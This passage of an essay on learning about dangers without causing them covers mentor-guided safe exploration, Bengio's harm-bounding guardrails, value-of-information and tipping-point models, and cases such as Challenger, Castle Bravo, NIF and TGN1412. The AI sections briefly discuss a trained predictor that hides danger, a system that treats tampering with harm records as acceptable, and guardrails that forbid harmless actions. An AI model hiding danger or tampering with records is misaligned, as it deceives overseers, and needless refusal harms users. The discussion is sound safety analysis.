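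This makes Mentee's exploration as safe as the mentor, but not its other actions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing a reward. They think it would be better for the mentor to veto dangerous actions, if the mentor can recognise them in time. But a mentor may avoid a very dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed it.

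In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues make avoiding catastrophe the whole objective. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. It never observes how risky its actions are. Its score is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of the probabilities for each step. A low average rate of mistakes is therefore not enough. If an agent makes 100 mistakes in a million steps, and each mistake has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of surviving is 0.6%.

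An agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, and an average risk of one in 40,000 for each wrong action, an agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It can then expect to take at least 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to survive.

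The algorithm that avoids this starts with a known class of policies that includes the mentor's. It asks for help at random steps and gives less weight to policies that disagree with the answers. At other steps it picks a policy according to these weights, which keeps wrong actions rare. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not, which keeps any wrong action from being very dangerous.

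The check relies on *local generalisation*, the assumption that advice carries over to similar situations, with an added risk of at most L times the distance between them. SafeOpt also needed a limit on how fast danger can grow with distance, but this algorithm can run without being given L. The class of policies must also be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes do little harm.

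Even under these assumptions, the agent's added risk and its rate of asking may approach zero very slowly. If one number describes each situation, the bound on the rate of asking falls roughly as T^(−1/6), where T is the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps. If ten numbers describe each situation, halving it takes over four trillion times as many. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but on this evidence, an agent in a complicated world could need supervision for a very long time.

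### Where the mentor's knowledge came from

In the grid experiment, the programmers told the mentor where the traps were. Human mentors have to learn about dangers in some other way. A doctor knows which doses are lethal partly because people or animals have died from them. When the doctor teaches an AI system to avoid those doses, the system never needs to enter the dangerous regime, but others already have. In such cases, the mentor has only changed who enters and when. This does not apply where people worked out the answer by calculation.

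A mentor can also keep a learner safe without knowing much. Guides who have only ever led parties through one valley may have no idea whether the next valley gets avalanches, but anyone who follows them will stay out of it. This protection lasts only while everyone can keep to the familiar route, because if a landslide blocks it, the guides have no experience of another.

Plaut and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, they suggest that it may be better to avoid the application. When nobody understands the danger, this is the cautious view again, except that it avoids the application instead of relying on a mentor.

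### Bans that safe evidence cannot lift

A guardrail with a strong guarantee may permanently forbid a harmless action. Suppose the true theory of the chemical plant takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen letters of text. Bengio's prior gives that theory a probability of roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 4 × 10⁻³².

Suppose a rival theory is identical to the true one, except that it predicts the next pull of the red lever will blow up the plant. Describing that exception takes 20 extra bits. Both theories fit every observation so far equally well, so the rival stays about a million times less probable than the truth. Even when the true theory has nearly all the probability, one in a million is far above α, so the guardrail keeps the rival and forbids the pull. This agent therefore never pulls the lever, unlike the agent that had to become optimal, which kept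 pulling it because of an imagined reward.

Bengio expects the set of plausible hypotheses to shrink as data accumulate, generally at an exponential rate. This is true of hypotheses that predict different data. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio also points out that more computing power would bring the system's estimates closer to the correct probabilities, even with limited data. This is an advantage over designs that become more dangerous as they become more powerful. But if the correct probabilities are 50% for A and 50% for B, even a perfect calculation won't show which is true.

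The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists excessive caution as an open problem. They note that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm no matter how much data the system has, and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. If the mentor pulls the lever in front of the system and nothing explodes, this refutes the theory that the pull causes an explosion. But if nobody knew beforehand that the pull was safe, the mentor has taken the risk that the guardrail was meant to prevent.

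Leaving the question open is sometimes useful. Bengio and colleagues consider a system that learns about harm from records. Under one theory, the records show when harm has occurred, and under the other, they show only when someone has recorded it. As long as the recording works, the data fit both theories equally well. If the recording ever fails, the faulty records will start to favour the wrong theory.

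A system that had to settle on one theory might choose the wrong one and then treat tampering with the records as acceptable. A small enough α probably keeps both theories under consideration until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the system can refuse to tamper from the start, even if the data never distinguish between the theories.

### Dangers that no hypothesis contains

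A false hypothesis that predicts harm makes a system too careful. Bengio considers leaving out a plausible hypothesis much more serious, because the system may then confidently approve a disastrous action. The system can't find the missing hypothesis by drawing hypotheses from its own model, since the model gives that one almost no probability.

Bengio has two replies. One is to add a more adventurous model that proposes unusual hypotheses, which the system can then check against the data. The system would explore hypotheses rather than actions in the real world. The other is to let the system consider every theory that people have written down and discard those that the data contradict. It would then miss only the theories that humans also miss.

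The second reply might have been enough on the Glória, since a system with some knowledge of mechanics and of the fact that cables can break could have warned about the brakes. But the reply offers no protection against a danger that nobody has imagined. If the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, no positive α is small enough for the guarantee to hold. Bengio and colleagues hope future bounds can work with partial theories, so that no single hypothesis has to be right about everything.

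The theorems in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues address a different worry, that training might produce a predictor that hides danger. They show that the probability of this is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training might favour the dangerous ones. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that the share is tiny because hiding a major danger takes many coordinated errors, and that the factor is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

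The 2026 paper does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. Its standard of safety is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the dataset, not what is true. The paper acknowledges that whether the dataset holds enough information to recognise the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". A predictor could therefore meet the standard and still approve a fatal experiment if nothing in the data or the prior suggested that it was dangerous.

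Bengio and colleagues reply that the system should allow a margin for errors in its estimates and abstain when it is very uncertain. This helps with hazards for which the system has some evidence. They also let developers add observations made after deployment to the dataset for a future predictor. If a new type of cable snaps in one city, the next predictor can use that failure to estimate the risk in other cities. The current predictor never trains on the consequences of its own answers, because that might teach it to steer events.

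## Whether the information is worth the risk of obtaining it

People can agree on how much a dangerous test would teach them and still disagree about whether to run it. Expected information gain can't settle the disagreement, because it measures only how far the result would move someone's probabilities. The *value of information* is how much the result can be expected to improve decisions. It equals the expected value of the best choice after seeing the result, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. Information that wouldn't change anyone's choice has no value by this measure, even if the expected information gain is large.

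### What a test is worth

Suppose a town is considering an activity that is worth 30 if safe. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case the town gets no benefit and loses 1,000. The town can first run a test that shows for certain whether the activity is safe, and start it only if it is.

| Choice | Result if safe (95%) | Result if dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
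| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead untested | 30 | −1,000 | −21.5 |
| Test first, at full risk | 30 | −1,000 | −21.5 |
| Test first, with the harm contained | 30 | −10 | 28 |

Without a test, the town should do nothing. A test at full risk is no better than going ahead without one, because the town suffers the same loss in the same 5% of cases. The contained test makes the prospect a good one.

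Both tests have the same expected information gain, 0.29 bits. Learning the answer without running a test would be worth 28.5 to the town. Running the contained test carries an expected loss of 0.5, and running the other carries an expected loss of 50. If the activity still brought in 5 when it was dangerous, the town would go ahead whatever the test showed, and the same 0.29 bits would be worth nothing.

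A test is therefore worth running only if it risks less than the real thing, and even then it may not be. In this example, a test that lost more than 570 in the dangerous case would be worse than doing nothing.

Repeating the activity doesn't change this. If each year is worth 30 and any danger shows up in the first year, two years are enough to make going ahead worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.95 × 60 − 50, or 7. But the first year already serves as the test, so a separate test at full risk would add nothing.

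The information is worth more when many towns can use it. Suppose a hundred towns are considering the activity, and it is either safe in all of them or dangerous in all of them. If they all go ahead untested, the combined expected value is −2,150. If one town goes first and the others wait for the result, it is 2,800. The first town takes the full risk, but the test puts only a hundredth of the total at stake. Drug trials work roughly this way. However, the first town itself still expects to lose 21.5, so it is unclear why it should agree.

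A contained test also has to detect the danger. Jain and colleagues say that people in drug and materials research often choose between cheap, inaccurate measurements and expensive, accurate ones. Suppose the town's contained test detects a real danger 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The test's value falls from 28 to 18.1, because there is now a 1% chance that it misses a real danger and the town then loses 1,000. If the test detects a real danger less than about 43% of the time, the town should do nothing even when the test finds no danger.

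The worse the catastrophe, the more accurate the test has to be. With a possible loss of 1,000,000, the contained test would have to detect the danger at least 99.94% of the time, and few contained tests are that reliable. At SPERT I, two tests gave no sign of the later pressure pulse, even though they melted some of the fuel.

### Small steps and large ones

In the cable example, where the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected gain was highest when the chance of a break was 50%. Dividing the gain by the chance of a break gives a different ranking.

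| Chance of a break | Expected gain (bits) | Bits per unit of risk | Bits per unit of risk, if only survival counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

By this measure the mildest tests are the best, and the ratio grows without limit as the load gets smaller. But most of this advantage comes from what the engineer would learn if the cable broke. If a break would kill the only person who could read the result, the mild test is only about 1.4 times as good as the severe one, and the case for testing the cable in many tiny steps is weaker.

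The ratio is also misleading because steps add up. Going straight to a load of 0.5 has a 50% chance of breaking the cable. If the engineer gets there in fifty steps of 0.01, the first step has a 1% chance of breaking it. Each step that holds rules out some of the lower levels, which makes the next step slightly riskier, and the last one has a risk of about 2%. The chance that all fifty hold is

0.99/1 × 0.98/0.99 × 0.97/0.98 × … × 0.50/0.51 = 0.5

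Everything cancels except the last numerator, so climbing to a level s carries a total risk of s, whatever the size of the steps. With a different prior, the total risk is the prior probability that the threshold lies below s. The risk of confirming by direct trial that a level is safe therefore equals the prior probability that it is unsafe.

The engineer does get more information by climbing. With n equal steps, the expected total is

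H(s) + s log₂ n

where H(s) is the gain from a single jump. For fifty steps up to 0.5, this comes to 3.82 bits instead of 1. But the extra 2.82 bits come entirely from the cases in which the cable breaks, because the engineer then knows on which step it broke. If the cable holds all the way, the engineer has learned one bit, that the threshold is above 0.5, and a single jump would have taught the same.

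Small steps help if the location of the threshold will be useful after the break. An engineer with a store of identical cables can use the breaking point of one when loading the next. Small steps also help if the harm depends on how far past the threshold people go. When a single jump to 0.5 crosses the threshold, it overshoots by 0.25 on average, while a climb in fifty steps overshoots by 0.005. If the farmers cut back at once, a lake may recover from a small overshoot but perhaps not from a large one.

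Small steps also help if something measurable, such as a safety margin or a warning signal, changes as the engineer adds weight. Otherwise, being able to stop at any point is worth less than it seems. Before a break, the engineer can learn only that nothing has broken yet, so they could have worked out where to stop before adding the first weight.

### A limited number of breakages

An engineer with several identical cables can afford to break some of them. Suppose there is time for ten trials. Each trial ends in a hold or a break, and the engineer can distinguish two possible positions of the threshold only if they lead to different records of holds and breaks. With at most k breaks allowed, the number of possible records is

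C(10, 0) + C(10, 1) + … + C(10, k)

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the ten trials end in a break. This is also the largest number of intervals that ten trials can separate.

| Breakages allowed | Intervals that ten trials can separate | Chance of a break in the first trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 9% |
| 2 | 56 | 18% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 50% |

The last column assumes that the threshold is equally likely to be in any of the intervals. With one breakage allowed, the engineer has to work upwards one interval at a time and will break the cable unless the threshold is in the top interval, so the chance of breaking it is ten in eleven. With two breakages allowed, the first trial can skip to the top of the tenth interval. If the cable breaks there, nine trials and one more breakage are just enough to search the ten intervals below. With ten breakages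 allowed, the engineer can halve the range with each trial, which is the most informative plan when cables cost nothing.

The fewer breakages people can tolerate, the milder the first test should be. The first few permitted breakages add the most information. Going from none to two raises the number of intervals from one to 56, which is 5.8 of the ten bits that unlimited breakages would allow. The top row describes a danger like the ignition of the atmosphere, where even one breakage is too many. The engineer may then use only loads that are certain to hold, and so learns nothing from the tests.

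### When to stop going further

Farmers fertilise fields to grow crops, and what they learn about how much fertiliser the lake can take is a by-product. Economists have modelled this situation, in which people benefit from going further, don't know where the tipping point is, and learn about it by reaching levels nobody has tried before.

The simplest version has an exact solution. Say that going from 0 to 1 would bring a total benefit of 100, spread evenly along the way, that crossing the threshold costs 60, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who has safely reached level Q knows that it lies in the remaining 1 − Q. A tiny further step of size d brings 100d and has a chance of d/(1 − Q) of costing 60. The two balance when

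100 = 60 / (1 − Q)

which gives Q = 0.4. The best policy is to go up to 0.4 and stop there for good, without ever finding out whether 0.41 was safe.

Now suppose earlier generations have already taken the level to 0.55 without harm. They should have stopped at 0.4, but their descendants should stay at 0.55. The record shows this level is safe, so lowering it would give up benefits without reducing the risk. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, prove a general version of this result, which the economists Tsur and Zemel first obtained in 1994. Within a certain range of levels, people should stay wherever they are.

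Climate policy has a similar structure. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) uses a numerical model of the climate and the economy in which the policymaker learns about the tipping threshold by watching how the system responds in each period. Wiskich (2019) describes each increase in temperature in this model as equally likely to trigger the tipping point, much like the even prior for the cable. The possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. The policymaker responds to the unknown threshold mostly by allowing less warming.

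In the model of Décamps and colleagues, the reserve fluctuates at random, and only a new low provides information about the tipping point below. If the reserve is a fishery's fish stock, the manager's best policy at a new low takes one of three forms.

Under one strategy for harvesting a stock with an unknown tipping point, the manager lets the stock recover and catches only the surplus above a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the lowest level the stock has survived, so after a new low the manager can lower the ceiling and keep a smaller reserve. The ceiling is also lower than it would be if the manager knew that the tipping point lay exactly at that level, so in this model uncertainty makes the manager somewhat less cautious.

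In another case, the stock is high enough that the manager should catch a large amount at once and then follow the ceiling rule. In the third, there is no best policy. The manager would like to catch a large amount at once if this didn't cross the tipping point, but can't know beforehand whether it would. Fishing quickly but continuously lets the manager notice the crossing and stop. A faster rate always does slightly better than a slower one, but an instant catch removes the chance to stop.

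These last two cases differ in how much harm overshooting does. If the manager would want to reduce the stock that far even after tipping, one large catch causes no regret. If the manager would then wish for more fish in reserve, tiny steps in quick succession are better. This agrees with the cable example, where small steps didn't change the chance of crossing the threshold but reduced the distance past it.

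### When the harm comes later

All of these calculations assume that a crossing is immediately apparent, which may not be true of the Greenland ice sheet. Liski and Salanié point out that the world may reach the temperature at which its melting becomes catastrophic in the near future, or may have passed it in the 1970s, and nobody can tell which because the ice responds so slowly.

They compare the problem to skating on thin ice. The ice cracks first and breaks later, and the harm depends on how far the skater is from the shore when it breaks. In their model nobody hears the crack, so the absence of a catastrophe so far can mean either that the threshold is still ahead or that people have already crossed it and the catastrophe is on its way. They call the probability that people have already crossed it the *legacy of the past*.

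Suppose that people raised the level in a single jump t years ago, and that the prior probability that this crossed the threshold was F. Once the threshold is behind them, the catastrophe arrives at a constant rate μ per year. If it has not happened yet, the legacy is

π = F e^(−μt) / (1 − F + F e^(−μt))

Each quiet year makes it a little less likely that they crossed. The table uses an F of 50% and a μ of 0.02, which means an average delay of 50 years.

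| Quiet years since the jump | Probability that people have crossed the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.5% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 27% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 150 | 5% |

Without a delay, the probability would fall to zero at once. Because of the delay, people take the whole risk on the first day but get the information over centuries. A jump with even odds of crossing yields one bit of information if the result is immediate, but with the delay, the expected gain in the first year is only about 0.01 bits.

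Small steps are much less attractive for the same reason. If people reach the same level in ten yearly steps, the probability that they have crossed into the dangerous regime is still about 48% just after the last one. A year is far too short to see the result of a step, so they take each step without having tested the previous one, though they may feel that they have.

Assuming a constant rate makes the mathematics easier but probably overstates the evidence for safety. Under this assumption, every quiet year is some evidence of safety. If an ice sheet needed at least a century to show any sign of collapse, the first hundred quiet years would be no evidence at all.

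Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, independently developed a similar model. They stress that two histories can lead to the same level today and still justify different beliefs. Survival is strong evidence that people haven't crossed the threshold if they rose to that level long ago and then held it almost constant, but almost none if they rose to it only recently. With the numbers in the table, the probability of having crossed is 12% for a jump made a century ago and 49.5% for one made last year. Anyone who looked only at the current level and the absence of harm would treat the two cases alike.

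### Whether a pending catastrophe calls for caution

It might seem obvious that people who may already have crossed a threshold should be more careful. Liski and Salanié find that this depends on whether they can still reduce the damage. In one class of cases, they show that the best policy is to keep going up to a level at which

marginal gain = μ/(μ + ρ) × [ (1 − π)hD + πD′ ]

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, D is the damage from a catastrophe, h is the chance of crossing the threshold per unit of further increase, given that people have not crossed it yet, and D′ is how much the damage grows with each unit. The first term in the brackets is the loss from possibly causing a catastrophe, and the second is the loss from making one worse if it is already on its way. The factor in front is always below 1 because a delayed loss counts for less. It is 1/2 if μ and ρ are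 both 2% a year.

A higher legacy shifts weight from the first term to the second. If the damage hardly depends on the level, the second term is small, and people who think they have probably crossed should go further. Liski and Salanié simulate an epidemic in which a planner cares mainly about production and fears that too many cases will make the health system collapse. Starting from 32 infected people, the planner lets infections grow and then holds them at a level between 50 and 110. The right level is 50 if a collapse is certainly not pending and 110 if it certainly is, because the more likely a pending collapse is, the more the planner wants to produce in the time left.

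A pending collapse is a reason to reduce infections if doing so would make the collapse much less deadly. In a second simulation, the planner cares more about deaths and starts with 230 infected people, a level that may already have triggered the collapse. The best policy begins with a complete lockdown, which lasts longer the higher the legacy is. As time passes without a collapse, the planner grows more confident that infections have not crossed the threshold and lets them rise back to 230, but no higher.

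Their model of a carbon budget, the unknown total of emissions that triggers a catastrophe, shows how much the timing of past emissions can matter. Suppose again that μ and ρ are 2% a year, and that each extra tonne brings a benefit of 1 but adds 6 to the damage if a catastrophe comes. If people have already emitted more than they should have, they should hold the total steady as long as the legacy is below one third. Above that, they should remove carbon from the air for a time and then return to the old total. With the legacies in the table, a society that reached its total a century ago should hold it steady, while one that reached the same total last year should temporarily reduce it.

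In Guillouet and Martimort's model, nobody can retreat because the stock only grows, and a catastrophe ends all future benefits. In one example, the tipping point has a 90% chance of being at the start and a 10% chance of being at a stock of 10. If the future didn't matter, the best action would have a size of 2. A decision-maker who knew the tipping point was at 10 would begin with an action of 0.59, to delay reaching it. One who thinks the tipping point has probably already been passed begins with 1.85, since there is probably nothing left to protect.

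If nothing happens for about five units of time, the probability of having crossed falls to 6%, because the average delay after a crossing in this example is one unit. From then until their stock reaches 10, after about 18 units of time, the uncertain decision-maker acts more cautiously than the one who knew. Surviving suggests that no crossing has occurred, which makes caution more worthwhile because there is now something to lose.

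Guillouet and Martimort also compare this decision-maker with one who would notice a crossing immediately, when the tipping point can lie anywhere in a range. Near the top of the range, both may have the same stock and the same clean record. The one who would notice a crossing knows that the tipping point is just ahead and, with the discount rate and delay from the last example, cuts the action to about a tenth of the short-term best. The other is almost sure that the tipping point is behind and acts almost as if the future didn't matter. The one who would notice a crossing can also expect a higher payoff at that stage, so the ability to detect a crossing is valuable even though it doesn't prevent one.

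Detection may also be possible but unreliable. Tankov (2025) models an uncertain carbon budget in which noisy measurements give some indication of whether the world has crossed the tipping point. People in this model are reluctant to cut emissions before the crossing but want to avoid the physical risks that follow it. The best policy alternates between strong and weak cuts as the perceived probability of having crossed rises and falls.

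People in office may also misjudge that probability. In *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (2026), Guillouet and Martimort consider decision-makers who can see the current stock but hold biased beliefs about the danger. They find that a cap on early actions can leave society better off, even though it also limits well-informed decision-makers.

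## How predictions about unvisited conditions have turned out

The value of a risky test depends on probabilities that people have to estimate before seeing the dangerous conditions. People made such estimates about a space shuttle, a hydrogen bomb, a fusion laser and a new drug, and we can now compare those estimates with what happened.

### Challenger

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers held a teleconference about whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and some engineers feared that cold rubber would not seal. The forecast was 31°F. The 23 earlier flights had taken off at between 53°F and 81°F, so predicting the state of the seals required an "enormous extrapolation" (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008, *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*). The company that made the boosters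 first advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, then withdrew the advice. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

The middle of the tested range was 67°F, and 31°F is about 2.6 half-widths away from it. By the formula for extrapolating polynomials, a prediction at that distance has 6.6 times the basic variance if the law is a straight line and about 3,600 times if it is a cubic. (Seal damage doesn't follow a polynomial, but the figures give an idea of the distance.)

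Seven of the 23 flights, however, had come back with damaged O-rings. A University of Waterloo statistics exercise uses the teleconference as an example of judging a trend from part of the data, because the participants considered only those seven flights. They had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the flights without damage are included. According to *Space Shuttle Explosion*, every flight at 65°F or below had seal damage, and no flight at 76°F or above did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four flights at 65°F or below would be among the seven damaged ones would be 1 in 253.

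In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used these data to estimate the risk that NASA could have calculated beforehand. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more, and estimated that waiting for 60°F would have lowered it to about 2%. No joint had failed catastrophically on an earlier flight, so they had to derive the probability from the steps between a damaged ring and a failed joint.

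Michael Lavine objected in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991) that the estimated risk below 53°F depends on the model chosen. He was right about the numerical estimate, because a curve that levels off below 53°F would fit the 23 flights just as well as one that keeps rising as the temperature drops. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz propose a model whose structure remains valid at every temperature, which avoids one kind of error, but their data also stop at 53°F.

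The decision whether to launch depended much less on the model. On the 1989 estimates, waiting would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, which is worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew is more than about nine times as bad as a delay. If the true reduction were a tenth of that, waiting would still be right as long as the loss was more than about 90 times as bad, and few people would put it lower. The engineers could not have predicted the failure with any precision, but they had enough evidence to justify delaying the launch.

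NASA saw little value in such calculations at the time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

### A bomb with twice the expected yield

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off Castle Bravo, an experimental hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and it produced 15. An explosion of that size was not far outside experience, since a 1952 test called Mike had produced 10.4 megatons (Martin and Rowland, 1982, *Castle Series, 1954*). But Bravo used a new kind of fuel, which contained lithium.

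For decades people attributed the error to a missing reaction. Natural lithium contains lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers supposedly counted on lithium-6 and ignored lithium-7, although fast neutrons can turn lithium-7 into tritium, which fuels more fusion. This explanation made Bravo a favourite example of a risk model that fails because it leaves something out. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) uses the example, taken from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, to examine whether the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider might be flawed in the same way.

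Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show that the lithium-7 explanation is false. When they ran the problem through modern weapons codes at Los Alamos, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with different codes. Physicists in 1954 did treat lithium-7 crudely, and their figure for how readily it makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July of that year. But Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in how the physicists described materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

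Bravo was the most heavily instrumented test of its series. The designers learned the yield by setting it off, but seventy years later nobody can say for certain why their prediction was wrong. As with the lake records, several causes can fit the same observation, even though this observation came from inside the dangerous regime.

The prediction was also better than its reputation. The best estimate was wrong by a factor of more than two, but the predicted range included the actual yield. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that eleven days before the test, the designers sent the task force an upper limit of 15 megatons, a yield they did not expect but thought safety planning should allow for. William Ogle, who commanded the scientists on site, planned aircraft distances and other safety measures around an even higher figure. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented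 immediate deaths.

The worst harm came from a different prediction. At the last briefing before the test, the commanders concluded that no fallout should reach Rongelap and Rongerik, two atolls to the east. It arrived within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The winds at the important heights were only about 10 degrees off the forecast, within the normal error for such forecasts. Fallout estimates made before the test were scaled up from measurements of Jangle, a surface explosion in Nevada of about 1.2 kilotons. Even the expected yield of the new test was five thousand or more times larger.

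Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, because the size of a mushroom cloud does not depend strongly on yield. Another test in the series, Union, produced 6.9 megatons and a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's. The argument seems right but incomplete. Martin and Rowland record no significant unexpected exposures of task force personnel from the five later tests, and Union, which took place on a barge in deep water, threw up less coral. Bravo's extra yield probably worsened an outcome that would have been bad anyway.

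Predictions for the series included large errors in both directions. Romeo, the next test, produced 11 megatons, about three times the prediction. Koon, the test after that, hurt nobody and is remembered by few people. It produced only 110 kilotons, and a concrete structure built to measure its blast received about a tenth of the expected intensity.

### Ten years to correct a simulation

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a target holding a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. It was built to reach *ignition*, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. Early estimates put the laser energy needed at about 1 megajoule, according to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022). The finished laser could deliver more than 1.8 megajoules.

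A two-year campaign to reach ignition ended without success in September 2012. The NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, reported that the first tests had used a laser pulse and targets "predicted to be sufficient for ignition". The laser had performed beyond its design and the targets were better than expected, but the results still fell short by about a factor of ten. In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012), NNSA official Christopher Deeney says the campaign would have succeeded if the computer codes had been accurate.

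The codes had an unusually good pedigree, since they came from a field with a thousand nuclear tests behind it. Deeney said the failure gave no cause for concern about the weapons themselves, because the laboratories could check the weapons codes against those tests. They had no such record for a capsule a few millimetres across. One review suspected that the capsule's outer layer was driving the fuel inwards too slowly or mixing with it, as Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* reported. The programme then turned to improving the codes until they agreed with experiment, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*

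Confidence that the National Ignition Facility would reach ignition had fallen by 2016, when an NNSA report quoted by the American Institute of Physics questioned whether it could do so in its current form. By mid-2022, *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* put estimates at that time of the laser energy needed at roughly 5 to 10 megajoules. The facility reached ignition on 5 December 2022 with 2.1 megajoules. The first estimate had been too low and the later ones too high, partly because the energy needed depends on the design of the target, which kept changing.

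One forecast did well. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* describes a statistical model that learned from both many simulations and the results of several earlier shots. In effect, it used the earlier shots to estimate the model discrepancy. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition* says that this approach gave the successful shot about a 50% chance of ignition a week beforehand, far higher than for any earlier design. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure above 70%.

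A single success is weak evidence that such a forecast was reliable. When the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance gains only a factor of 1.4 in credibility over one who gave it 50%. The reduced need for extrapolation is more informative. The best earlier shots had produced about 0.7 times the laser's energy and this one produced 1.5 times, so the forecasters had to extrapolate by a factor of about two, using data from the same machine. In 2012 the codes had been ten times too optimistic. Failed shots put nobody in danger, so the researchers could keep trying through ten years of wrong predictions.

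### The drug that monkeys tolerated

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to stimulate immune cells called T cells. In March 2006, at a London hospital, six healthy men became the first people to receive it. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, all six were gravely ill as their immune systems released large amounts of signalling molecules, and their organs began to fail. They survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

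The monkeys had seemed a suitable stand-in because the antibody binds to the same receptor in people and monkeys. Later research found that one type of T cell carries this receptor in people but not in the monkeys. These cells were probably the main source of the reaction, so giving the monkeys a higher dose would not have revealed the danger.

The factor of 500 was also misleading, because the men's dose was tiny by weight but would occupy roughly 90% of the receptors, close to the maximum. The British government's expert group recommended that trials of such drugs start from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, estimated partly from tests on human cells, and that doctors give the first dose to one person and wait. In London, a one-day wait after the first infusion would probably have spared five of the six men, but the infusions were about ten minutes apart, so all six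 had the drug in their blood before its effects were clear.

Harm of this kind is rare. *Quantifying the Risks of Non-Oncology Phase I Research in Healthy Volunteers* (Emanuel et al., 2015) pooled 394 early trials run by the drug company Pfizer. Of the 11,028 people who received a drug, 34 (about 0.3%) had a serious adverse event, and none died or had a life-threatening reaction. With no deaths in a group that size, the true death rate could still be as high as about one in 3,700, the upper limit at 95% confidence. In January 2016, a volunteer died in a trial of another company's drug in Rennes, France. The figures also come from a single company, and many early trials involve drugs that people have taken before.

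It would be easy to conclude that animals predict human reactions very well. Olson and colleagues (2000) tested this more directly in *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*. They took 150 compounds that had turned out to be toxic in people and looked up the animal studies. Animals had shown a matching effect for 71% of the human toxicities. Rodents alone had shown one for 43%. (Because every compound on the list had harmed someone, the study can't say how often animal tests raise a false alarm.)

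A method that misses more than a quarter of toxic effects would not by itself make trials as safe as Pfizer's. Much of the safety must come from how companies run the trials: they start with a low dose, increase it gradually and have doctors watch for early symptoms. Most drug reactions also begin mildly and fade when the dosing stops. The good safety record is therefore much stronger evidence for predicting and then entering slowly than for relying on prediction alone.

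### Distance, missing mechanisms and signals

The forecast for the successful laser shot extrapolated a little beyond the data, while the forecasts for Challenger and for Bravo's fallout extrapolated far beyond it. Staying close to the data does seem to help, but only if closeness is measured by the quantity that governs the danger, and people often learn which quantity that is afterwards. Bravo was close to Mike in explosive power, but its fuel was new. A dose of TGN1412 was far below the tested range in milligrams but near the top of it in occupied receptors. Anyone who quotes a safety factor assumes that it is based on the quantity that governs the danger.

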